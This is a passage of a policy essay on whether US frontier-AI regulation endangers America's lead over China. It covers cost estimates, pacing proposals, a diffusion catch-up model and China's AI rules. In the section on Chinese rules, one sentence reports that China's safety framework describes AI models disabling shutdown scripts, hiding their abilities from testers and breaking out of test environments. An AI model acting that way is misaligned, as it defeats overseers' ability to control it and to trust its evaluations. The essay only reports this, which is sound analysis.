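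The companies' own explanations also need some caution, because a company in a dispute with a regulator has a reason to blame the law for a delay, and outsiders can't see whether the product was ready. Predictions are even less reliable. Mowshowitz quotes an industry group, the Chamber of Progress, that called the RAISE bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, so according to Mowshowitz it would have required nothing of any of the 9,000.

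In June 2026, the US government blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the clearest case of a government withholding a frontier model. The block relied on export controls, so relaxing SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not have prevented it.

### Conflicting state laws and the $600 billion estimate

Opponents of state regulation often argue that the number of laws burdens developers more than any single law does. The best-known figure comes from the trade group CCIA, whose *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

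The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contracting. CCIA expects the federal government to spend $1.3 trillion over ten years on consultants, accountants and other professional services. It starts with a survey's finding that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive, assumes that preemption would raise adoption by 20 percent, and multiplies the two figures to get a 3 percent saving.

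The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, and applies the government's usual 17.3 percent share of GDP to the gain. But it credits the whole gain to preemption, which is correct only if AI would add nothing to the economy through 2035 as long as state laws stood. CCIA itself predicts only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits into later years. If CCIA had used the 20 percent from its contracting estimate here too, the tax gain would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. The 20 percent is also an assumption, which CCIA doesn't support with any measurement.

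The total also varies widely with the inputs. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion, assuming a larger productivity gain from AI and using a different growth forecast. Broadband Breakfast notes that the later figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The main problem with CCIA's estimate is that it measures how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI, not how quickly frontier developers work. The 131 state AI laws it counts as enacted in 2025 come from a list last updated on July 10 of that year, before either SB 53 or the RAISE Act became law. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion. That projection doesn't measure frontier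 developers' speed either, since the law deals with discrimination by organizations that use AI to make decisions about people. Alexander, who thinks frontier rules cost developers little, also believes that laws like Colorado's could do real damage, because they burden small businesses and nonprofits that have no compliance staff. A legislator could therefore accept both figures and repeal Colorado's law without relaxing any rule on frontier developers.

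Frontier developers face more than one state law, but so far they can comply with all of them at once. Morrison Foerster notes that New York adopted California's revenue test. The two states have different deadlines for reporting an incident, but a developer can meet both by reporting within New York's 72 hours. New York can also accept an equivalent federal report in place of its own. Illinois's audits add cost but don't conflict with the other states' rules. If states began to impose duties that no single model could satisfy, the cost of compliance would rise sharply. That would be a good reason to adopt a national standard, but not to weaken the rules.

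### Rules meant to slow developers

Most safety rules slow developers as a side effect, which good drafting can reduce, but a pacing rule is meant to slow them and has failed if it doesn't.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes how such rules might work in the United States. The group forecasts AI progress and worries that AI systems will soon speed up AI research so much that people lose control of them. Its central proposal would reserve at least 70 percent of each company's computing power for running finished models for outside customers, so the company could keep earning money, and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

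Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check the division. They wouldn't try to separate safety research from capability research, because the two are hard to tell apart. Instead, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, on the theory that no company will pay for a breakthrough its competitors get for free. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated training data, since otherwise they could use the 70 percent to improve their models indirectly.

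This rule would slow a developer far more than SB 53. The AI Futures Project assumes that some safety research would improve capabilities anyway, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would. If a company had been using half its compute to improve its models and now had, in effect, 10 percent, the formula above would convert that fivefold cut to a delay of about 8 to 17 months. The figure is only illustrative, because the rule would start around the time AI could fully automate software engineering, and the link between compute and time may be quite different by then. The group also suggests a trial run with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent. By the same formula, the delay would be roughly 8 to 71 days, or less if a company already devotes that much to safety.

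Another of the group's proposals would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would hardly slow companies if AI helps only a little with research, so someone who doubts that AI will soon improve itself should expect little delay from the rule. But if each new model greatly speeds up work on the next, the rule would slow companies a lot, just when the group thinks a slowdown is most needed.

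The AI Futures Project also proposes a complete halt to capability work as a stopgap. Its ideal is a cap on the risk that each company may create, with independent assessors estimating that risk. It accepts that a country can't slow down alone for very long. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, so it treats a year as the limit on a unilateral American slowdown.

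Premise 1 is plainly true of pacing rules, and people who cite foreign rivals against those rules are pointing to a real drawback. Politicians who treat "AI regulation" as one thing use the delays that the strictest proposals would cause to argue against the lightest laws.

### Regulation and competitiveness in other industries

Frontier AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects over time. But economists have measured the effects of older rules for decades, especially pollution rules, which, like AI safety rules, protect people other than the buyer and seller.

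*Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, the classic review by Adam Jaffe, Steven Peterson and colleagues (1995), examined studies of whether strict rules had driven industry abroad. If they had, American exports should have suffered most in the industries that spent the most on pollution control, and companies should have built new plants where rules were weaker. In the studies reviewed, these effects were mostly small, statistically insignificant or dependent on the method. One explanation the review offered was that compliance made up only about 2 percent of production costs on average, although the share was higher in some industries, such as chemicals and oil refining. Another was that America's main trading partners had similar rules, in which case premise 3 fails as much as premise 1.

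Later researchers had better data and found somewhat clearer harm. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed studies of trade, jobs, productivity and plant location in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They concluded that a country that adopts strict rules before others can suffer small but statistically significant losses in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, access to customers and the quality of local workers mattered much more than the rules did.

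Averages can hide large effects on the companies that a rule binds. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) used about 1.2 million observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. The Clean Air Act set stricter rules for counties with dirty air than for counties with clean air, which let the researchers compare similar factories under different rules. Productivity at polluting factories in the strict counties fell by about 2.6 percent, and by nearly 5 percent after correcting for factory closures and rising prices. That loss is real, but it would not by itself let a rival take over an industry.

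The cost shares in this research are close to Alexander's 1 to 2 percent, and frontier developers, like refiners, are large companies with expensive equipment. But a steelmaker whose costs rise by 2 percent loses some sales, which it can win back later. Some people who fear a Chinese lead in AI believe the first country to reach a certain capability will win permanently. If they are right, even a short delay could be disastrous, and studies of trade in steel or chemicals can't rule that out.

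Some supporters of regulation go further and claim that good rules make companies stronger. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde made the best-known version of this claim, now called the Porter hypothesis, in 1995. They argued that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that a well-designed rule pushes companies to find improvements they had overlooked. They said the savings could offset part of the cost of compliance, or even exceed it. Their evidence was a series of company case studies, which can show that such savings happen but not how often.

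Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied the same year, asking why companies would need a regulator to find profitable improvements. They cited government figures for 1992 in which savings offset less than 2 percent of American spending on pollution control.

Economists have since split the hypothesis into a weak version, that rules cause some innovation, and a strong version, that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying. The weak version has fairly good support. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) compared American manufacturing industries over time and found that when compliance spending rose by 1 percent, research spending later rose by about 0.15 percent, although the number of patents didn't clearly change. The strong version has some support too. Eli Berman and Linda Bui (2001) found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive under unusually strict air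 rules, while productivity fell at refineries elsewhere. But this is one industry in one region, and the Greenstone study of all manufacturing is evidence against the strong version. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that rules encourage cleaner technology, but the gains don't seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs.

Abiri cites Porter and van der Linde, as well as Dechezleprêtre and Sato, to support the claim that well-designed regulation often helps technological progress. Dechezleprêtre and Sato support this only in part, since they found low costs and some innovation but no net gain for the companies. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, but does not mention the subsidies that both companies received.

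A version of the Porter hypothesis is plausible for some AI safety rules. SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect their model weights, and Alexander argues that better security would also keep Chinese spies from stealing the weights. If it did, the rule could lengthen the American lead. Customers may also trust a tested model more. Nobody has measured either benefit yet.

Forecasts made before a rule takes effect may be wrong in either direction. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared government forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, with the rules' actual costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. Advocates of regulation often quote this result but tend to omit the study's other findings. Regulators had also often overestimated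 how much a rule would accomplish, for instance because some companies didn't comply, so the benefits may have been smaller than predicted too. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high, except under rules that used economic incentives, where companies found cheaper methods than expected. Because the forecasts all came from government agencies, the study can't show how far to discount a figure from a trade group such as CCIA, or how far to trust one from an advocate such as The Future Society.

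Two studies of other kinds of rule found much larger harm to innovation. In France, many labor rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below this threshold were less likely to innovate and responded less when demand for their products grew. These companies apparently avoided growth that would bring them under the rules. Using an economic model, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by 5 to 6 percent. Nearly all of the loss was in minor improvements, because companies that expected to cross the threshold anyway had reason to aim for innovations big enough to justify the added burden.

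Frontier AI laws have thresholds too, and a developer just under $500 million in revenue could in theory limit its growth to avoid the heavier duties. That would be a strange choice, because the estimates above suggest it would give up millions in revenue to avoid perhaps a million dollars in compliance costs. French companies that pass 50 employees, by contrast, take on lasting obligations that are heavy for their size. The finding that major innovations were hardly affected is also mildly reassuring, since frontier AI developers compete on major innovations.

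The other study concerns the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. Janßen and colleagues argue that the missing new apps would have included some hits, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. They estimate that the law will eventually reduce the value users get from apps by about a third. Some of the decline may have had other causes, because the law affected the whole store at once and left no unaffected apps for comparison. The study also doesn't put a value on the privacy users gained.

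The GDPR study is the most worrying of this research for digital products, but the GDPR covered hobbyists and giant companies alike. Many app makers earned so little that the cost of a few hours of legal advice was reason enough to quit. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover such people, because no hobbyist trains a model with 10^26 operations. The study would become relevant if legislators extended frontier duties to the many small companies that adapt other developers' models. New York's original bill took a step in that direction by covering some cheaper models distilled from frontier ones, but the final act dropped the provision.

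## How far ahead American developers are and how long a lead lasts

The best public American models are probably four to ten months ahead of the best Chinese ones. For premise 2, though, the size of the lead matters less than whether the time a developer saves without a rule would still add to that lead when it was needed. If Chinese developers get much of their progress from American work, most of the added lead would disappear within a year.

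### The gap from 2023 to late 2026

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model, finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, and counts the months in between. This raw lead measures how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the top model was always American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

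The argument that leads don't last often relies on figures from early 2025. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reported that the top American model's lead on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap didn't keep closing after that. On Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, eight months after its release. In April 2026, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had seen, and put it about eight months behind. Stanford's 2026 index reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the top models, according to Caixin Global (2026), which is slightly wider than in February 2025 if Stanford used the same measure.

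Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. That month Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third in a worldwide ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by mid-September Kimi K3 was ninth, behind newer American models.

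Autumn estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ widely. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October, down from 9 percent in May, because a new DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test against 83.4 for Anthropic's best. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 28 percent. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which accounts for some of the difference.

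David Sacks argued after Kimi K3's release that the United States should not slow itself down with excessive regulation. But the ranking that caused the alarm lasted only a few weeks. Regulation is also an unlikely explanation for China's gains that summer, because American developers were under very light rules.

### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on whether developers can see the test questions in advance. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that aren't public, put it eight months behind. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defense researcher, found that Chinese models trail by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs tune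 their models to the tests, possibly without meaning to. Other labs do this too, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, which calls subtle tuning to benchmarks the standard at a remarkable number of labs and says many of them buy training data for the tests they are behind on.

Percentage gaps in test scores are also a poor guide to how long a lead is in time. When a test is easy for every strong model, all the scores are close to the maximum. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The average gap depends heavily on which tests are included, so Bloomberg's 3 percent is not good evidence that the lead is only a few weeks.

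The gap also varies by task. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. On a test involving 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Months later, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was still behind on cyber tasks, by 6-7 months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap is also large on long programming jobs, where GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 26, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026).

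People who worry about military power should therefore assume a larger American lead than the general rankings suggest. The recent change is more serious for people who worry about lost sales. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

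Testers can calculate different leads, in months, from the same scores. Scores jump with each new release, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. The blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*: match the Chinese model to the next American model above it, match it to the next one below, or compare smooth trend lines for the two countries. The first two methods misstate the gap in opposite directions.

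Some well-known figures compare open and closed models rather than countries. Epoch AI found that models with open weights, which anyone can download, were four months behind closed models on average in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, put that gap at 4.4 months in September, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. These figures are still a reasonable estimate of the gap between the United States and China, because most leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't.

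All of these measurements leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts a gap of four to seven months for that model only if one counts from public release dates and ignores Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Chinese developers may be holding models back too. Public models are the right comparison for a company selling software abroad, but someone who fears that AI will soon speed up AI research should care most about the models that developers use internally, and there is no public measurement of those.

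### How American advances reach China

The United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, according to figures Abiri cites. Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates that this should give it a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is shorter, which suggests that something besides compute is helping Chinese developers keep up. They may use their chips more efficiently. They also benefit in several ways from diffusion, meaning what a follower gains from the leader's work.

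Researchers deliberately publish methods that anyone can use, and developers release model weights, which lets others run, study and build on their models. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outsiders soon made many models from it. Open weights now help China less at the frontier, because the leading American developers keep their weights secret and the strongest open models are Chinese.

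Distillation has become the most disputed channel. A developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had aggressively distilled American models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of running a coordinated distillation operation against it. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress came from distillation. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026), says that American labs use enormous amounts of compute to advance the frontier and that Chinese developers can learn from the results.

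Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs. Abiri notes that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. A contract can stop researchers from handing over a particular secret to a new employer, but not from using general know-how. Knowledge can also be stolen. An intruder stole details about OpenAI's technology in 2023, and the AI Futures Project believes that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. If so, China could steal superhuman AI right after an American company builds it, however long the American lead had been.

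Fast diffusion weakens the case for deregulation in two ways. Abiri stresses that an earlier release gives rivals an earlier start on copying, which cancels part of the gain. The AI Futures Project stresses that if American developers slow down, Chinese developers have weaker models to copy and slow down too.

### A model of catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a way to estimate the size of these effects. Gan assumes that each month the follower gains a fixed amount *a* from its own research, plus a fixed share δ of the gap *G* between itself and the leader from copying. Its speed is therefore *a* + δ*G*, and its gains from copying shrink as it catches up.

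If the leader stops completely, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Solving this for the time at which an initial gap *G* reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

The raw lead is the time the leader needed to cover the distance between the two sides, which is *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months if both were moving at the same speed before the halt. Catch-up takes longer because the follower loses its main source of help as it gets closer.

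Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, which put the raw lead at about four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. If the raw lead is six months and capability is measured in months of the leader's normal progress, the gap is 6. The follower was keeping pace before the halt, so *a* + 6δ = 1. The only values that also give a catch-up time of 12 months are *a* of about 0.2 and δ of about 0.13. Diffusion therefore supplied about 80 percent of the follower's progress before the halt, and its own research supplied the other 20 percent. After the halt, the follower closes the first half of the gap in less than four months but needs more than eight for the rest.

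The table repeats the calculation for other raw leads, always with a 12-month catch-up time. Gan gives the diffusion shares, and the last two columns follow from the same equations.

| Raw lead | Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Slowest speed at which the leader is never overtaken | Time for half of a one-time gain to disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 94% | 6% of its former speed | 3 months |
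| 6 months | 80% | 20% of its former speed | 5 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 42% of its former speed | 9.5 months |

The last column is the most relevant to premise 2. If repealing a rule puts American developers one month further ahead and they then return to their usual speed, the wider gap gives Chinese developers more to copy, so the extra month shrinks. With a six-month raw lead, about six days of the extra month would be left after a year and about one day after two years.

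A rule that permanently slows the leader reduces its lead by a smaller percentage than its speed. If the leader moves at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ. If the leader became 10 percent slower, its raw lead would fall from 6 months to about 5.8, because the follower would also end up 10 percent slower. At half speed, the leader would still have a raw lead of about 4.5 months. Its catch-up time would drop further, from 12 months to about 7, which would leave less time for a complete halt later.

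The leader can slow down only so far without losing its lead. If its speed, *v*, is less than *a*, the speed the follower could manage with nothing to copy, the formula gives a negative gap, so the follower eventually overtakes. In a fuller version of the model, research speeds up as AI improves, and cutting research compute in half slows progress by less than half. In that version, the leader stays ahead as long as it spends at least about 0.9 percent of its compute on making models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. At 0.5 percent, it loses the lead after about 20 months. The 5 percent that the AI Futures Project would allow is safely above the threshold, although the catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months along the way.

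These results depend on the AI Futures Project's figures for the lead and the catch-up time, which are judgments. Nobody has measured the 80 percent, which is the value that makes those two figures consistent in the model. The reasoning is also partly circular. The AI Futures Project thought China would need a year because it already believed that much of China's progress came from American models and algorithms, so Gan's result quantifies that belief but doesn't confirm it.

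If the belief is wrong, the conclusions change a great deal. Without diffusion, a six-month raw lead would give the leader only six months before a follower moving at constant speed caught up. An extra month gained by deregulation would then last, and a slower America would not slow China. Diffusion may be falling. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation in October and that the gap could grow to nine months as access to chips also tightens. If those defenses work, they would lengthen the American lead, but they would also make premise 2 more plausible, since any months gained would disappear more slowly.

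### Could a short lead be enough?

In the commercial version of the argument, a brief lead could last if customers got used to American products and found it hard to leave. Abiri gives Microsoft's office software, which has more than 400 million paid users, as an example of a platform that could keep them. But so far, being first with the best model has brought little lasting advantage. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the top model for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has stayed on top for much more than three months. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese models with open weights. Closed models earned 96 percent of the revenue there in mid-2025, though, so heavy use of cheap models doesn't mean American companies have lost their best-paying customers.

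The more serious reply is that AI may come to speed up its own development, which would make a lead of a few months decisive. Abiri concedes part of this, saying that giving up regulation might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits for national security. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from being able to automate the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A follower six months behind when the leader finished would have made less than a third of the progress. A six-month lead is modest today, but at that point it could be the difference between AI that helps engineers and AI that outdoes every expert.

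This possibility is a good reason not to dismiss short leads, but it doesn't support relaxing every rule now. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. If diffusion is as strong as the group believes, most of a month added to the lead in 2026 would be gone by then. The possibility of a speed-up is a much stronger argument against a rule that would slow developers during it, such as a cap on research compute.

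A decisive lead also has to survive theft, which would be most tempting when the model was most valuable. And a leader that falls behind for a while may still win. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it. The leader still finishes first after restarting, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy once it is in front. Gan acknowledges that the simulations can't show whether a temporary lead would be decisive. That depends on what a country could do with a few months of superior AI before its rival caught up.

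## China's own rules and its likely response

Chinese developers work under binding rules, which for public releases are stricter than anything in American law. The simple version of premise 3, that China leaves its companies alone, is therefore false. It is harder to say whether China's rules resemble those American developers want to avoid, and whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did.

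### What China requires of developers

The central rule is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had published a draft that April and then softened it. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, check users' real identities, and retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve the data and drops the identity check, the three-month deadline and a separate set of fines. It also exempts anyone who develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

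The political rules stayed. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state. Services that could sway public opinion, in practice nearly every public chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Samm Sacks writes that this review is mainly meant to check that models comply with censorship, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, a column on what the West misunderstands about Chinese AI safety.

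The technical standard for the assessment supports that reading. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published it in February 2024. Its list of 31 risks includes subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement, but not biological weapons or loss of control. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse.

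Two later laws added less. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and strengthen safety supervision, but it sets no specific duties for frontier developers.

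The authorities do enforce the rules on public services. Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Companies told Samm Sacks in the summer of 2026 that they were worried about complying with a new rule on companion chatbots, which is meant to prevent self-harm and suicide. Some had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores. Neither case concerned catastrophic risk.

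### Chinese rules on frontier risks

Chinese regulators now describe catastrophic risks in much the same terms as American safety researchers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September under the CAC's guidance, warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may advance faster than humans can control it. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of test environments into real systems. But the framework is non-binding and calls innovation the first priority. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, explains that such frameworks feed into national standards, which shape industry rules and company practice.

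Some binding rules may follow. In a May 2026 policy, three Chinese agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior, and officials have begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents, The Standard reports. On November 3, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up legislation to cover AI models from development to use. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. The agency also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under looser rules.

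China also makes concessions to its industry. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that a draft from the National Data Administration would let AI companies cite reasonable precautions they took as grounds for reduced liability.

The closest Chinese counterpart to an American frontier threshold is in a draft export rule. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the commerce ministry's October proposal to require licenses for sending core model technology abroad. The rule would cover models trained with at least 10^26 operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), and models ranked among the world's top ten on public tests. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control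 over key tech* (2026), but the draft would also keep valuable technology in China.

### How the two countries' rules compare

| Subject | China | United States | Stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government review before public release | Compulsory for most chatbots, mainly for political content | Voluntary | China |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Compulsory nationwide | No national rule | China |
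| Published plan for catastrophic risks | Recommended practices only | Compulsory in California | United States |
| Models used only inside the company | Exempt from the Interim Measures | Regular risk summaries to California | United States |
| Reports of AI safety incidents | Disclosure rule in preparation | Within 15 days in California | United States |
| Outside checks | State-backed testing | Independent audits in Illinois | Depends on the model and state |

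The reason for a Chinese rule doesn't matter to premise 3, because a month spent checking a chatbot for forbidden opinions delays its release as much as a month spent checking whether it can help make a weapon. A compulsory American test before release would therefore put American companies at less of a disadvantage than its opponents suggest, at least in the Chinese market, where their rivals already have to wait.

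A model can pass China's political review and still help someone attack a power grid, so Americans can't count on Chinese rules to protect them from Chinese models. This is a reason to want an agreement on testing.

Premise 3 still partly holds because China exempts internal models. China's release check delays sales but not research, so an American pacing rule that capped research compute would have no Chinese equivalent. American disclosure rules have no close Chinese equivalent either, but they burden developers so little that the difference hardly matters.

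Compute thresholds also affect American and Chinese developers unequally. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by October 20, 2026, had reached SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. If those estimates are right, SB 53 covers none of these models, even if Californians use them every day. The EU's threshold of 10^25 does cover the largest ones. American legislators worried about fairness could lower the threshold or add a capability test, as the Chinese ministry has done, without relaxing the rules for American companies.

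### Is China racing?

Thompson (2026) notes in *How China Thinks About AI* that people who insist China won't slow down often admit they aren't experts on China.

There is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. The state is paying for some of this through a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), set up in 2025.

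China also has a military and security motive. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government that believes this has reason to want equally strong models of its own.

China's official plans mostly concern using AI throughout the economy. Transformer points out that the AI+ initiative, the main national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't moved to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and AI for physical machines, while American companies put hundreds of billions of dollars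 into data centers.

This is strong evidence against a secret crash program, but weaker evidence that China would accept a slowdown, because a government that wants AI in every factory still benefits from better models. Chinese companies may also spend less because they have to. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. With more money and chips, they might behave much as American companies do.

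The official documents are also changing quickly. The AI+ plan left out superintelligence, but the September framework discusses AI that improves itself. Beijing may have started to take the most extreme possibilities seriously, which could make it more cautious or more determined to build such AI first.

Companies can race even if their government doesn't ask them to. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code for AI chips, wrote in a September blog post that he keeps training systems that may soon replace him because other companies' models would end his career anyway if he held back. He said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu also didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. American developers make a similar argument about China.

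### Can talk of a race start one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. If American officials believe China is racing, they restrict its access to chips and speed up their own companies. Chinese officials take this as an attempt to hold China back, so they fund domestic chips and stronger models. American officials then cite those efforts as proof that China was racing.

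According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, China eventually retaliated against the October 2022 US restrictions on chip exports by limiting critical minerals, and Huawei has been rebuilding the chip supply chain inside China. TC260's framework lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk in their own right. Samm Sacks told Transformer about a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, held just after the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

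Talk of a race is unlikely to be the only cause of the competition, though. China set its 2030 goal and began subsidizing its chip industry years before the export controls. AI also offers enough money and military power to make rivals compete for it, whatever their leaders say, and the race would be real even if it began with a misunderstanding. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument gives American officials a good reason to stop exaggerating China's aims, but it doesn't show that China would slow down if they did.

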